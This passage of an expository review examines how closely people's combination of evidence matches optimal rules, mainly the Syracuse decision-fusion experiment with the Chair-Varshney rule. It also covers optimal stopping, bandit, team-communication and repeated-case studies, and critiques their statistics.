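The censored rule improves much more, from 0.57 to 0.82, but mainly because of how it treats weak evidence. If every report falls below the threshold, the total is zero and the rule defaults to no. With two sources, this is the only way it can differ from the full rule, as long as both sources are better than chance. The gap between the full rule's 0.80 and the censored rule's 0.57 means the two rules differed on at least 23% of two-source trials, so many reports must have been weak. With 20 sources, at least one report usually passes the threshold, and the censored rule's output is nearly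 the same as the full rule's. Its match value would therefore rise even if people behaved the same way throughout.

### How much people differed

Individuals differed widely around these averages. With five sources, one of the 21 people in the early report matched the Chair-Varshney rule on 54% of trials and another matched it on 98%. In the larger group, Vempaty and colleagues found match values from 0.32 to nearly 1, though they don't say which rule the 0.32 refers to. A value that low would not be remarkable for majority vote.

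Some of this spread is bound to be luck, because each person judged only a limited number of cases. Vempaty and colleagues give two different counts in their 2017 paper, and both remain in the printed journal version. They describe 200 trials per person in the procedure, 50 for each number of sources, but report in the analysis that each person typically did 100 trials, 25 for each number.

The early report also gives 25 trials, but this cannot be right for everyone. With 25 trials, one miss gives a match value of 0.96, so nobody could score 0.98. The person with 0.98 must have judged at least 40 five-source cases. Fifty trials would fit both reported values exactly, since 27 matches give 0.54 and 49 give 0.98.

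The papers do not separate real differences between participants from luck, but the published averages are enough for an estimate. If all 60 people had the same 83% chance of matching the rule on each trial, their match values would still vary with a standard deviation of 0.075 over 25 trials, or 0.053 over 50. The observed standard deviation with five sources is 0.18. Removing the luck leaves about 0.17, whichever trial count is correct. With two sources, it leaves 0.15 or 0.16. At least four-fifths of the variance therefore reflects lasting differences between participants, which is a strong reason to model people individually.

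These differences could arise because some participants guessed, rather than because people combine evidence differently. If one participant in five was bored and pressed keys at random, while the other four matched the rule on 91% of trials, the group would have an average match value of 0.83 and a standard deviation of 0.17 or 0.18, much like the real one. Many other mixtures would fit equally well, but this one shows that the average may be a poor description of a typical participant. The person who matched on 54% of trials could well have been guessing. Students working for course credit may also guess more often than doctors reading scans.

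Guessing gives a value of 0.5 on average, so a value far below that would need another explanation. Half the participants used one key for yes and half used the other, and a participant who mixed up her keys would turn good judgements into mismatches. The flip model would represent her as reversing most of her answers at random, although she makes the same mistake every time.

### The hierarchical model

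Vempaty and colleagues built these differences into a three-level model. The lowest level is the individual, who follows the flip model with one rule and one match value.

The level above the individual is the crowd, such as the students in one experiment. A set of probabilities, q, gives the chance that a member of the crowd uses each rule. Among the people who use a given rule, match values follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its average is α / (α + β), and a larger α + β means that people's match values are more alike.

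The top level, the population, describes how q, α and β vary between crowds, which could be students, online workers or older adults. The experiment used a single crowd of students, so only the individual and crowd levels rest on data. Vempaty and colleagues say that researchers would have to repeat the experiment with other crowds to study the population level.

To fit the model, the researchers first found the rule with the highest match value for each person and each number of sources, and treated it as that person's rule. They left out majority vote and the censored rule, which were never anyone's best match. They set q to the share of people assigned to each remaining rule. They counted a person towards both rules if two tied, and rescaled the shares to add up to one. To find α and β, they picked 70% of a rule's users at random, fitted a beta distribution to their match values, repeated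 this 1,000 times and averaged the results.

| Number of sources | Rule | Share (q) | α | β | Average match value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Chair-Varshney | 0.26 | 3.52 | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| 2 | Most accurate source | 0.47 | 4.82 | 1.03 | 0.82 |
| 2 | Most reliable report | 0.27 | 3.70 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| 5 | Chair-Varshney | 0.84 | 5.35 | 1.06 | 0.83 |
| 5 | Most accurate source | 0.10 | 53.41 | 13.11 | 0.80 |
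| 5 | Most reliable report | 0.06 | 77.69 | 53.86 | 0.59 |
| 10 | Chair-Varshney | 0.81 | 5.45 | 1.01 | 0.84 |
| 10 | Most accurate source | 0.10 | 28.24 | 15.68 | 0.64 |
| 10 | Most reliable report | 0.09 | 45.92 | 23.25 | 0.66 |
| 20 | Chair-Varshney | 0.80 | 6.04 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| 20 | Most accurate source | 0.09 | 18.28 | 8.55 | 0.68 |
| 20 | Most reliable report | 0.11 | 29.71 | 15.76 | 0.65 |

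The last column follows from α and β. Under the fitted curve, about half of the people using the Chair-Varshney rule with five sources have a match value above 0.87, and about 7% have one below 0.60. Most people in this group stay close to the rule, and a few are not much better than chance.

The estimates for the two shortcuts are much less reliable. With five sources, 6% is only about four people, so each fit used about three. Their fitted match values have a standard deviation of 0.04. Luck alone gives a standard deviation of 0.07 over 50 trials, so even four people with identical habits would usually vary by more than 0.04. The large α and β therefore reflect a few people who happened to have similar scores. Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge that limited data may explain why these parameters change so much with the number of sources.

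The model also treats the same 60 people as a different group for each number of sources. A person's rule is supposed to be fixed, but the fitting can assign her one rule for two sources and another for five. Her answers with two sources don't help identify her rule with five.

### Did people change rules?

According to the fitted shares, 26% of people used the Chair-Varshney rule when they had two sources, and 84% used it when they had five. Vempaty and colleagues conclude that more people followed suboptimal rules when there were few sources.

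Much of this rise comes from counting one rule twice. With two sources and an even prior, the Chair-Varshney rule always follows the report with the larger weight, which is the same as following the most reliable report. The two rules have the same match value with two sources, 0.80, and nearly identical shares, 26% and 27%. Someone who followed the Chair-Varshney rule perfectly would have counted towards both, and the rescaling would have reduced the share of each.

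The published shares imply that, with two sources, between 36% and 56% of people matched the Chair-Varshney rule at least as well as they matched the most accurate source. The exact figure depends on how many people matched all the rules equally well. A rise from that range to 84% is still considerable, but much smaller than a rise from 26%.

The rest of the rise may also have occurred without a change of rule. Suppose a participant ignores the yes-rates and weights each vote by the log-odds of the source's accuracy. With two sources, she always sides with the more accurate one, so the analysis would record her as following the most accurate source. With five, several weaker sources can outvote the best one, as they can under the Chair-Varshney rule. If the yes-rates are close to one half, her answers will almost always match the optimal rule's. She would then appear to switch from a shortcut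 to the optimal rule, although she had used the same rule on every trial.

Vempaty and colleagues did not include this accuracy-weighted vote among their five rules, though it was a natural candidate because participants could apply it without converting to error rates. Until someone tests it, we cannot conclude from the experiment that people use different rules for two sources than for five.

With 10 or 20 sources, the people classified as shortcut users may have been close to guessing. They matched their assigned rules on only 64% to 68% of trials, which is a poor fit for rules that take almost no effort to apply. Following the most accurate source, for example, only requires finding the largest number in a column. The fitting assigns everyone a rule, and a person who guesses will match one rule slightly better than the others by luck. If 12 of the 60 participants guessed, about half or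 more of them would be classified as shortcut users, which would account for most of the roughly ten people the model puts in that group.

### The majority-vote figures

The match values for majority vote are the strangest in the experiment. People agreed with the majority of their five sources on only 46% of trials, but with the Chair-Varshney rule on 83%. Because five sources cannot tie, the 46% figure, taken literally, means that people went against most of their sources more often than not.

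For both averages to be right, majority vote and the Chair-Varshney rule must have given different answers on at least 37% of trials, which would be surprising for ordinary sources. With five independent sources who have accuracies of 90%, 80%, 70%, 70% and 60% and err equally often in both directions, the two rules differ on only 8% of trials. Sources who hardly ever said yes could make the figure much higher, because one yes from such a source can outweigh several noes, but most people taking a memory test do not answer that way.

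The figures for two sources are even harder to explain. When two sources disagree, the paper's formula for majority vote gives "no", so it differs from the more accurate source only when that source says yes and the other says no. Two independent sources who are each right 75% of the time disagree on 37.5% of words, and the more accurate one says yes in about half of those cases, or 19% of trials. The reported match values of 0.81 and 0.47 are possible only if majority vote and the more accurate source differ on at least 34% of trials.

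An error in the calculation, or an undescribed difference in how Vempaty and colleagues applied the rule, seems more likely than a real dislike of majorities. The spread between people also suggests this. Comparing everyone's answers with an unrelated list of yeses and noes would give match values near 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.07 to 0.10 by chance. The majority-vote figures have averages of 0.45 to 0.47 and standard deviations of 0.09 to 0.10.

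If these figures are wrong, so is the reason for leaving majority vote out of the model. In the example with five sources, a participant who always followed the majority would agree with the Chair-Varshney rule on 92% of trials. The analysis would record her as a user of the optimal rule who flips 8% of her answers, even though she ignored the accuracy figures and made no random choices. The experiment may have included many such participants or none.

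### Mistakes that the sources share

A participant who departs from the Chair-Varshney rule may still give the better answer, because the sources may share false memories of words such as "murder". Experimenters usually choose the words on each person's list at random so that the peculiarities of individual words even out. But Vempaty and colleagues gave everyone the same list because they wanted many answers to each word under nearly identical conditions.

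Suppose the sources say yes to 80% of listed words and 20% of new words overall, but a new word like "murder" feels so familiar that 65% of the sources say yes to it. With 20 sources, a typical result is 13 yeses and 7 noes. Each vote has a weight of 1.39, so the Chair-Varshney total is +8.3, and the rule gives a probability of more than 99.9% that the word was on the list.

Suppose also that 90% of sources say yes to such a word when it was on the list. A rule that used the error rates for this kind of word would then give each yes a weight of 0.33 and each no a weight of 1.25. Its total would be −4.5, which means there is about a 1% chance that the word was on the list. A participant who answered no would be right, despite the mismatch.

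Participants could use this kind of knowledge because they saw the word itself, while the Chair-Varshney rule received only the votes and the error rates. We don't know how often they did so. The papers report how often people agreed with each rule, but not how often the people or the rules were right about the words. Since the only possible answers are yes and no, either the participant or the rule must be right whenever they disagree. If the participants were right in many of these cases, much of the disagreement would be due to errors by the reference rule.

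### Was the behaviour random?

The experiment does not directly test the claim by Vempaty and colleagues that people fuse decisions stochastically, because the papers do not report anyone judging the same case twice. The design used 200 words for at most 200 trials, so participants had little chance to do so.

In the early report, Vempaty and colleagues planned to examine individual cases where people and the rule disagreed, hoping to find a psychological explanation. The 2017 paper instead compares overall match values for a longer list of rules. Its five rules do not include the accuracy-weighted vote, and none takes the word into account.

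Examining the mismatches more closely could still narrow down their causes. Many participants judged the same word, though often with different sources. Random flips would spread the mismatches evenly over the words, so if dozens of people departed from the rule in the same direction on "murder", the word or the sources' shared mistakes would be a better explanation. The confidence ratings could also help, because a participant using a different rule might be quite sure of her answer when she departed from the Chair-Varshney rule, while one who found the case close would probably give a low rating.

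The data contain most of what this would need. For each trial, the records include the word, the true answer, the sources' votes, their accuracies and yes-rates, and the participant's decision. They could also settle the questions about majority vote and the number of trials. Vempaty and colleagues give an address for the data on the Open Science Framework, a public repository. The Syracuse memory laboratory that took part in the study links to data for many of the papers on its list, Memolab's *Publications & Data*, but not for this one.

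The most direct support for random flips is that people agreed with the Chair-Varshney rule 83% of the time whether they had five, 10 or 20 sources. The flip model predicts this constant rate, whereas a logit chooser with a fixed slope should agree more often as good sources are added. The rise would be smaller in a group that includes people who guess, because they match the rule about half the time, however many sources they have. But if one person in five guessed and the others matched the rule 91% of the time with five sources, the average could still rise to 90% with more sources. No such rise occurred in the experiment.

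Random flips are only one way to produce a flat line. If the sources make the same mistakes, 20 votes provide less evidence than the Chair-Varshney total suggests, and participants have less reason to agree with it. With 20 sources, participants also saw 20 votes, 20 accuracies and 20 yes-rates on one screen, so they may have made more errors or skipped some rows. For example, if there are 21 independent sources, each right 70% of the time, a participant who counts only the first five votes will agree with the full rule on 84% of trials, without any randomness in her decisions.

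## How agreement changes with the person and the size of the task in other experiments

In the Syracuse experiment, people varied widely in how closely they matched the Chair-Varshney rule, but their average match value was almost the same with 5 sources as with 20. The experiment used one task and one group of students. Researchers have also compared people with a computable best answer in other tasks, but they made the tasks larger or harder in different ways, and few measured the match value.

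A task can grow in at least four ways. The number of sources is how many pieces of evidence go into one judgement. Task load is how many judgements a person must make in a given time. Problem length is how many decisions in a row make up one problem, as when someone views flats one after another and must accept or refuse each on the spot. Computational difficulty is how much work it takes to find the best answer.

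Computational difficulty can change while the number of items stays the same. In a knapsack problem, a person must pack the most valuable load that a weight limit allows. Suppose she can choose from one 6 kg item worth £66 and two 5 kg items worth £50 each. If the limit is 11 kg, she can take the item with the highest value per kilogram, add whatever still fits, and get the best load, worth £116. If the limit is 10 kg, the same method leaves her with £66, although the two smaller items are worth £100 together. Someone who always used this method would find the best load on easy problems and miss it on hard ones, without any randomness in her choices.

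### Knowing when to stop

Optimal stopping problems give the clearest evidence on problem length. Participants see numbers between 0 and 100 one at a time and try to pick the highest. They can take a number only when it appears, and any number except the highest counts as wrong. The optimal rule is to take the first number that is the highest so far and above a threshold, which falls as fewer numbers remain. With five numbers, the thresholds for the first four are about 82, 78, 69 and 50, and participants who reach the fifth must take it.

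Lee, O'Connor and Welsh (2004), in *Decision-Making on the Full Information Secretary Problem*, gave ten people 20 problems at each of three lengths. The participants found the highest number 54.5% of the time with 10 numbers, 47% with 20 and 43% with 50. The optimal rule's long-run success rate falls only from about 61% to 59% over the same range, so the gap between people and the rule grew from 6 percentage points to 16.

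The apparent effect of length may come from the particular problems used, because all ten people solved the same set of 20 at each length. Over 20 problems, the optimal rule's score would typically differ from its long-run average by about 11 points, so the long problems may have been unlucky ones. They also came last, when people had more practice but may have been tired.

The ten people's overall scores ranged from 33% to just over 60%. Some of this range is due to luck too, because a good decision can still turn out badly. Luck could account for up to about half the variance between people, compared with at most a fifth in the Syracuse experiment. In *A Bayesian analysis of human decision-making on bandit problems*, Steyvers, Lee and Wagenmakers (2008) point out that performance can be measured with less noise by whether someone follows the optimal process than by whether she gets a good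 outcome.

Lee and colleagues also tried to identify each person's rule. They compared the optimal thresholds shifted up or down by a constant, a single threshold for the whole sequence, and a rule of watching for a while and then taking the next number higher than all the earlier ones. For five of the ten people, there was strong evidence for one of these rules at two or more sequence lengths. Three of them kept the same rule throughout, and the other two changed rules when they reached the problems with 50 numbers.

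A larger study gives better evidence that people's habits carry over from one length to another. Guan, Lee and Vandekerckhove (2015), in *A Hierarchical Cognitive Threshold Model of Human Decision Making*, analysed data from 101 people who solved 40 problems with five numbers and then 40 with ten. With the numbers rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, their model sets a person's threshold at position k of m to

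τ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ*) + β + γk/m)

where τ* is the optimal threshold and Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. A positive β makes the person too demanding, and γ changes how quickly her standards fall. With β = 0.5 and γ = 0, she wants at least 92 from the first of five numbers, when 82 would do, and 97 from the first of ten, when 92 would do. A third quantity, her accuracy of execution, describes how reliably she follows her own thresholds. The model therefore separates a systematic deviation from noise, which a match value cannot do.

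When Guan and colleagues fitted the biases β and γ separately for each problem length, the model matched people's choices on 86% of the short problems (five numbers) and 84% of the long ones (ten numbers). When each person had to have the same β and γ at both lengths, it still matched 81% and 82%. Someone who is too picky with five numbers therefore tends to be too picky with ten. The model also predicted a person's choices at one length from their choices at the other, with 69% success for the long problems and 74% for the short ones.

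The study compares these predictions with random choice, which would succeed 10% and 20% of the time. A stricter comparison would use the average participant's thresholds, because on many problems any sensible set of thresholds leads to the same number. The 81% to 86% figures measure agreement with a model that the researchers fitted to each person's own choices, so they are not comparable with Syracuse's 83%.

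A person's match value for whole problems would also fall as the problems got longer, even if she remained just as reliable on each decision. If she agrees with the optimal rule on 98% of her accept-or-refuse decisions, she has a 92% chance of agreeing on four in a row and an 83% chance of agreeing on nine.

### Too easily satisfied, then too demanding

*A Linear Threshold Model for Optimal Stopping Behavior* (Baumann, Singmann and colleagues, 2020) kept the sequence length at ten and examined the thresholds more closely. In the first experiment, 129 people each tried 200 times to buy a cheap plane ticket, with prices that averaged $180. Participants earned more for a cheaper ticket, even if it wasn't the cheapest. The highest price they would accept rose in a nearly straight line as the sequence went on, while the optimal limit follows a curve.

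The clearest mismatch came at the ninth ticket, when only one more remained. The optimal rule accepts any price below the $180 average, so it would accept half of these tickets, but participants accepted only 28%. Random flips cannot explain the difference, because prices are equally likely to fall on either side of $180, so wrongly refused tickets would balance wrongly accepted ones. Logit noise around the same limit would also cancel out. Participants were too selective near the end, although they had accepted prices too readily near the beginning.

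The reference rule may have been slightly wrong as well. It minimises the expected price, while the payment also depended on the cheapest and most expensive tickets in each sequence. But this difference could hardly lower the best acceptance rate to 28%.

A second experiment varied how common cheap tickets were. The optimal rule is to search longer when cheap tickets are common, but the best straight-line rule is to search longer when they are rare. People followed the straight-line pattern, so they searched too long when cheap tickets were rare and stopped too soon when they were common. An analyst who knew only the optimal rule could easily have mistaken both errors for noise.

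People's choices were also noisy, and the noise followed the logit pattern. In the fitted model for the first experiment, a person accepts a ticket $10 below her limit 89% of the time, but one $2 below it only 60% of the time. Together, the noise and the straight-line rule reduced people's earnings by only 6% compared with an optimal player's.

Experience can bring people closer to the optimal rule. Goldstein, McAfee and colleagues found that players who repeated a stopping game came close to the optimal thresholds after a few games. Baumann and colleagues saw no improvement over 200 problems, but they had taught participants the distribution of prices beforehand, which left less to learn.

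*A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Human Decision-Making on an Optimal Stopping Problem* (2006) presented evidence that people use thresholds, but *Cognitive models of sequential choice in the optimal stopping task* challenges that assumption. A fitted threshold can still predict what a person will accept even if she decides in some other way.

### Bandit problems and optimistic players

Participants in a stopping experiment usually know the range of numbers or prices to expect, whereas those in a bandit problem choose repeatedly among options with unknown chances of paying out. Trying an unfamiliar option may reveal a better one, but it uses up a turn.

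Steyvers and colleagues studied 451 people who played games with four options and 15 turns. They found the optimal strategy by working backwards from the last turn, when a player should take the option with the highest expected payoff. The strategy depends on how common the player believes good options are. Suppose a player has two turns left. She has never tried option 1, option 2 has paid out once in two attempts, and option 3 has paid out twice in five. If she believes good options are common, she should try option 1. If she is very pessimistic, she should choose option 3, and for beliefs in between, she should choose option 2.

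Each of the three choices is therefore optimal for a player with certain beliefs. An experimenter who assumed one set of beliefs would record a player with different beliefs as making mistakes, and these might look random because they would include trying unfamiliar options at unexpected moments. Steyvers and colleagues avoided this by estimating each person's beliefs from her choices. They also allowed for noise with a version of the flip model, in which a player takes the best option with a fixed probability and otherwise picks one of the others at random.

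The researchers compared this account with three simpler strategies. People differed clearly in which strategy described them best and in the values of its parameters. Some of these differences correlated with general intelligence. Everyone played games of the same size, so the experiment supports the finding that people differ greatly, but it cannot test the finding that size matters little.

### More teammates and more messages

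Westby and Riedl (2022), in *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams*, studied a task closer to decision fusion. They put 145 people into 29 teams of five, and each team had to identify which of five suspects had committed an art theft. Everyone received the same clue about the culprit, and each person also received one of five other clues. Team members then had five minutes to exchange messages, but the researchers randomly assigned each team a network that determined who could write to whom. At the end, each person gave their own answer.

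People identified the culprit less accurately when their own clues were less informative. Westby and Riedl take this as a sign of cognitive overload, but even a perfect reasoner would often do worse with less evidence, so the drop in accuracy does not show that people's reasoning had become less reliable.

More surprisingly, teammates with more communication partners did worse, even though they had access to more information. A computer model that received the same messages did best in the most connected positions, and did 20% better than people with four partners.

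Each partner sent an average of 3.1 messages, so a person with four partners had about 12 to read, while a person with one partner had about three. Both had five minutes and also had to write messages. The experiment therefore increased the number of sources and the task load together, and either could have caused the decline.

The computer model gives each message a weight, which multiplies the plausibility of the suspect it mentions. The effect is larger for suspects who seemed unlikely before. A weight of 1 changes nothing, while a weight below 1 counts against the suspect. Westby and Riedl looked for the weights that made the model most accurate, and for those that best fitted people's answers:

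| Message about a suspect | Most accurate weight | Weight that best fits people |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely not | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Maybe not | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Maybe | 1.95 | 1.45 |
| Definitely | 2.00 | 2.00 |

On these figures, people ignored "maybe not" and gave too little weight to "maybe". The paper concludes that they also paid too little attention to messages that ruled a suspect out, but the fitted weight for those messages, 0.10, counts more heavily against the suspect than the best weight, 0.35. The paper's discussion gives different numbers from its results table, with best weights of 0.25 for "definitely not" and 0.9 for "maybe not", and a fitted weight of 0.05 for both. If those were right, people would have treated "maybe not" as almost conclusive evidence against the suspect.

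The evidence that people's weights differ from the best ones is also weaker than the reported p-value suggests. Westby and Riedl report a p-value of 0.012 for the difference in fit between the two sets of weights, but that is the value for a test of one parameter. Three weights differ, and a test that allowed for all three would give a p-value of about 0.095.

With the most accurate weights, the model was right 77.2% of the time, compared with 66.2% for people, and agreed with people on 71.3% of answers. A model fitted for agreement agreed with them on 79.7% of answers. Even a version that left out the messages from a person's teammates agreed on 73.0%, though it still used the person's own messages, which may have stated their conclusion.

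We can learn little from the experiment about lasting differences between people. Westby and Riedl estimated how much attention each person paid to her teammates, and found that this strongly predicted whether she got the answer right. But they analysed only one answer per person, and estimated her attention from that same answer, so we can't tell whether she would do as well with another set of clues.

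### Does one rule describe a person?

Seror (2026), in *How Many Mechanisms?*, had far more data on each person. He analysed 686 people who each made between 400 and 560 choices between two gambles, and asked how few simple rules could account for their choices. Three of his eight rules use a single payoff from each gamble, and choose the gamble whose worst, best or most likely payoff is higher. Three others are simplified versions of theories about regret, disappointment and salience (the tendency to focus on the most striking contrast). Of the last two, one always picks the gamble on the left and the other always picks the one on the right.

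Seror assigned each choice to a rule that would have produced it, using as few rules as possible. His concentration index is the sum of the squared shares of choices assigned to each rule, so it is 1 if a single rule explains every choice. The rules "left" and "right" can together account for any list of choices, so the index cannot fall much below 0.5. The average index was 0.545, compared with 0.517 from "left" and "right" alone.

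None of the 686 people made choices that all fitted a single rule. This means little on its own, because one slip in 500 choices is enough to fail the test. People also faced each pair of gambles 20 times, so anyone who changed their choice even once could not have followed one of these rules throughout.

The index itself is more informative. Someone who followed one of the eight rules but chose against it 17% of the time, about the average rate of mismatch in the Syracuse experiment, would have an index of at least 0.70. For a person with the average index of 0.545, none of the rules can account for more than about 71% of her choices. That is a poor fit when there are only two options, so the typical person in this study is not well described as following one of these rules with a few slips.

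A person who appears to use a mixture of rules may still follow one consistent rule that is missing from Seror's list of eight. Seror left out rules that need a personal parameter, such as how strongly someone dislikes losses. The list also omits maximising average winnings, so a person who did this perfectly would appear to use a mixture of rules.

To test whether noise around a more flexible rule could explain the index, Seror fitted standard models of risky choice to each person and simulated new choices with logit noise. Under prospect theory, which allows for distorted probabilities, the real choices were more concentrated than the simulated ones for 61.5% of people at the 5% significance level. In a stricter test that treated the gambles as a random sample, the share fell to 22.7%. So the choices of at least a fifth of people contain patterns that prospect theory with independent logit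 noise does not reproduce.

A separate dataset covered 139 people who saw each pair of gambles only once. A model that gave each person their own standard for what counts as a gain or a loss failed the same test for only 1.4% of them. The test was less sensitive here because each person made only 70 choices, but the result suggests that a personal rule can explain much of what a general rule does not.

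### Why a larger task can push agreement either way

Extra sources usually strengthen the evidence, but they also leave a person less attention for each report. These effects can cancel out almost exactly. Suppose the noisy-inference doctor, who adds a separate error to each report, has a fixed amount of attention to divide between them. If the variance of her error on a report is inversely proportional to the attention it gets, then with four times as many reports, each error has four times the variance and there are four times as many errors to add up. The standard deviation of her total error therefore grows in proportion to the number of reports, and so does the evidence when there are many sources. For example, if the sources are independent and each is right 70% of the time, a doctor who agrees with the Chair-Varshney rule 84% of the time with 5 sources will agree 82% of the time with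 either 11 or 21.

That is very close to the flat 83% in the Syracuse experiment, which might otherwise suggest that the number of sources makes no difference. An experimenter could test this explanation by giving people time in proportion to the number of reports. If divided attention had been limiting agreement, agreement should then rise with the number of sources.

In Westby and Riedl's teams, by contrast, the drawbacks of extra partners may have outweighed the benefits. Extra partners sent more messages but not necessarily more evidence, since several people could pass on the same clue, and every message took up some of the five minutes. Longer stopping problems do not provide stronger evidence. A person who faces 50 numbers instead of 10 has more chances to stop at the wrong one, and the optimal rule's success rate is also slightly lower.

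Computational difficulty affects agreement in another way. A knapsack problem can be harder without having more items or less time for each, but a shortcut that works on easy problems may fail on harder ones. Agreement would then fall because the person's rule and the optimal rule would choose different items.

### Which results can be compared

| Experiment | What grew | What the researchers measured | Result |
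|---|---|---|---|
| Syracuse decision fusion | Number of sources, from 2 to 20 | Match with the optimal rule | 80% with 2, then 83% |
| Lee and colleagues | Problem length, from 10 to 50 | How often people found the highest number | Fell from 54.5% to 43% |
| Guan and colleagues | Problem length, from 5 to 10 | Match with each person's own fitted thresholds | 81% and 82% |
| Westby and Riedl | Partners and messages together | How often people named the culprit | Fell with more partners |

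The percentages in the last column are not comparable because each row measures something different. The trends within each experiment are safer to use, but only the Syracuse trend shows how agreement with an optimal rule changes. The decline in Lee and colleagues' experiment is not evidence against that trend, because the experiment measured accuracy instead of agreement and varied length instead of the number of sources. Westby and Riedl's decline is more relevant because their participants also combined reports from other people, but it occurred with a higher task load.

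Agreement with a reference rule was 83% in the Syracuse experiment and 71.3% in Westby and Riedl's team experiment, but guessing would give 50% in the first and about 20% in the second. If people either followed the rule or guessed, they would have followed it about 66% of the time in Syracuse and 64% in the team experiment, so the two results are closer than they first appear. However, Westby and Riedl chose their weights to give the best results on the same teams, so their reference rule is not optimal in the same sense as the Chair-Varshney rule.

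The finding that people differ generalizes more easily across tasks. It holds in both stopping problems and bandit games, and in stopping problems a person's bias at one length helps predict her choices at another. The data that Guan and colleagues used could also provide a fairer test of the effect of size, because the same people solved problems of both lengths. The test would compare each accept-or-refuse decision with the optimal threshold instead of the person's own. But everyone solved the short problems first, so the effect of length would still be mixed up with the effect of practice.

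## Showing people the same case twice

A fixed rule, even a bad one, always gives the same answer for the same input. If a doctor sees the same reports twice and changes her answer, no fixed rule that uses only those reports can explain both answers. Repeating cases is therefore the most direct test for noise, and the Syracuse papers do not report such a test.

Acerbi and colleagues compared models, and the main weakness of that method is that it tests only the rules researchers have thought of. Repeating a case also avoids this weakness, because a changed answer counts against every fixed rule.

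### What two answers can show

If each of a doctor's answers independently follows a fixed rule with probability 0.83, two answers to the same case agree when both follow the rule or both depart from it:

0.83² + 0.17² = 0.72

Another doctor might use her own rule, which differs from the reference rule on 17% of cases. Her match value would also be 83%, but she would give the same answer every time she saw the same case. A third doctor might use a rule that differs from the reference rule on 10.6% of cases and also make random slips 8.2% of the time. Her match value would be 83% as well.

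| Doctor | Mismatch both times | Mismatch once | Mismatch neither time | Two answers agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips only | 3% | 28% | 69% | 72% |
| Different fixed rule | 17% | 0% | 83% | 100% |
| Some of each | 9.5% | 15% | 75.5% | 85% |

A researcher who showed each case once could not tell these doctors apart, but two showings separate them clearly.

The agreement rate also limits how random a person can be. Suppose a researcher knows only that a doctor changes her answer on 28% of repeated cases. If she is equally unreliable on every case, she gives her less usual answer 17% of the time. At the other extreme, she could be perfectly consistent on 44% of cases and toss a coin on the other 56%. A perfect model of her rule would then be wrong about half of the coin tosses, or 28% of all her answers. Every other way of spreading the noise over cases falls between these two, so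 even a perfect model could predict only between 72% and 83% of her answers.

A doctor can agree with herself every time and still have poor judgement, for example if she calls every scan healthy. Even a doctor who ignores the scans and says "healthy" at random nine times out of ten gives the same answer both times for 82% of repeated scans, on average. Researchers therefore need to compare the agreement they find with the agreement expected by chance.

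### Memory, learning and fatigue

The calculation assumes that the second answer is independent of the first, but a doctor who remembers her first answer may simply repeat it. If she does this for half the cases and would otherwise agree with herself 72% of the time, her agreement rises to 86%. An analyst who didn't know this would estimate that she flips 8% of her answers, when the true figure is 17%.

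Learning has the opposite effect. Suppose a doctor with one 90% source and three 70% sources follows the best source in January and has learned the Chair-Varshney rule by June. She will change her answer on about 6% of cases, even though she never answered at random. Every change would be from the best source's answer to the Chair-Varshney rule's answer, so a researcher who suspected learning could look for this pattern.

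Fatigue is harder to spot from agreement alone. Suppose a doctor follows her rule 95% of the time when fresh and 75% of the time when tired. If she sees each case once in each state, she agrees with herself on 72.5% of cases. A doctor who follows her rule 83% of the time all day agrees with herself almost as often.

A longer gap between showings makes people less likely to remember the case but gives them more time to learn. Researchers can hide the repeats among new cases and check whether agreement between the two judgements depends on the length of the gap or changes over the course of the experiment.

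### The repeated cards

Drugowitsch and colleagues used hidden repeats in the last of their three experiments with tilted cards, the task in which people's errors grew with the number of items. Each deck had a typical tilt, but its cards varied widely around it. With two decks, the typical tilts were 45 degrees to either side of vertical, and a card at θ degrees contributed

L = sin(2θ)

to the log-odds in favour of one deck. Even a card at exactly 45 degrees was therefore only 2.7 times as likely to come from one deck as from the other. The best strategy was to add up the evidence from all the cards. A coloured ring around the cards showed which tilts went with which deck, and participants learned the correct deck after each answer.

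The first two experiments, with 22 and 17 people in the analysis, measured where the errors arose. For the task with two decks, the researchers fitted a model with separate noise in seeing the tilts, in inference (working out what each card implies and adding up the results) and in choosing an answer.

| Where the variability arose | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the tilts | 5.8% | 1.1% |
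| Inference | 88.7% | 96.1% |
| Choosing an answer | 5.5% | 3.2% |

In simulations with one kind of error at a time, errors in inference alone made 13% of choices differ from the optimal ones in the first experiment and 16% in the second. Errors in seeing the tilts affected about 2% of choices, and errors in choosing an answer affected about 3%.

These shares indicate where the errors arose, but not whether they were random. For example, someone who always gives the last card double weight makes the same errors of inference whenever she sees the same cards.

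The third experiment, with 18 people in the analysis, was designed to separate the two. Participants saw each sequence of 4, 8 or 12 cards and later saw it again unchanged. They also saw it with the cards in a different order, with the tilts mirrored around the deck's typical tilt, and with both changes. Nobody reported noticing the repeats.

The analysis treats the evidence that a person takes from each card as

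correct evidence + f(card) + ε

where f is a systematic error that returns whenever the card does, and ε is a fresh random error. When a sequence appears again, f pushes the answer in the same direction as before and ε does not. The rate at which people agree with themselves therefore shows how large one is compared with the other, and the analyst doesn't need to know what the systematic errors are.

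People changed their answers to many of the repeated sequences, but less often than they would have if all their errors had been random. Drugowitsch and colleagues attributed 33% of the excess variability to systematic errors when there were two decks and 37% when there were three. The rest was noise, mostly in inference. Noise in seeing the tilts and choosing an answer made up less than 10% of the total.

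The altered sequences helped identify the systematic errors. Shuffling or mirroring the cards does not change the optimal answer, but both made people less consistent. People gave too much weight to the most recent cards and to cards that were nearly vertical or horizontal. These habits explained 72% of the systematic error with two decks but only 46% with three, so the repeats also revealed other fixed errors that the researchers could not identify.

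A rule can also depend on something outside the sequence. Participants slightly favoured whichever deck had been correct on the previous trial. The previous trial was usually different when a sequence was repeated, so this habit could lead even someone who followed a rule perfectly to change their answer. The researchers accounted for this habit and found that it explained only 7% of the systematic part with two decks and 1% with three.

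The experiment also tested for two common problems with repeating cases. If people had remembered their earlier answers, they should have agreed with them more often when the repeat came soon after the original, but there was no significant difference between close and distant repeats. Agreement was also similar in the two halves of the experiment, so a slow change of strategy probably doesn't explain the disagreements. With 18 people, however, the tests could have missed small effects.

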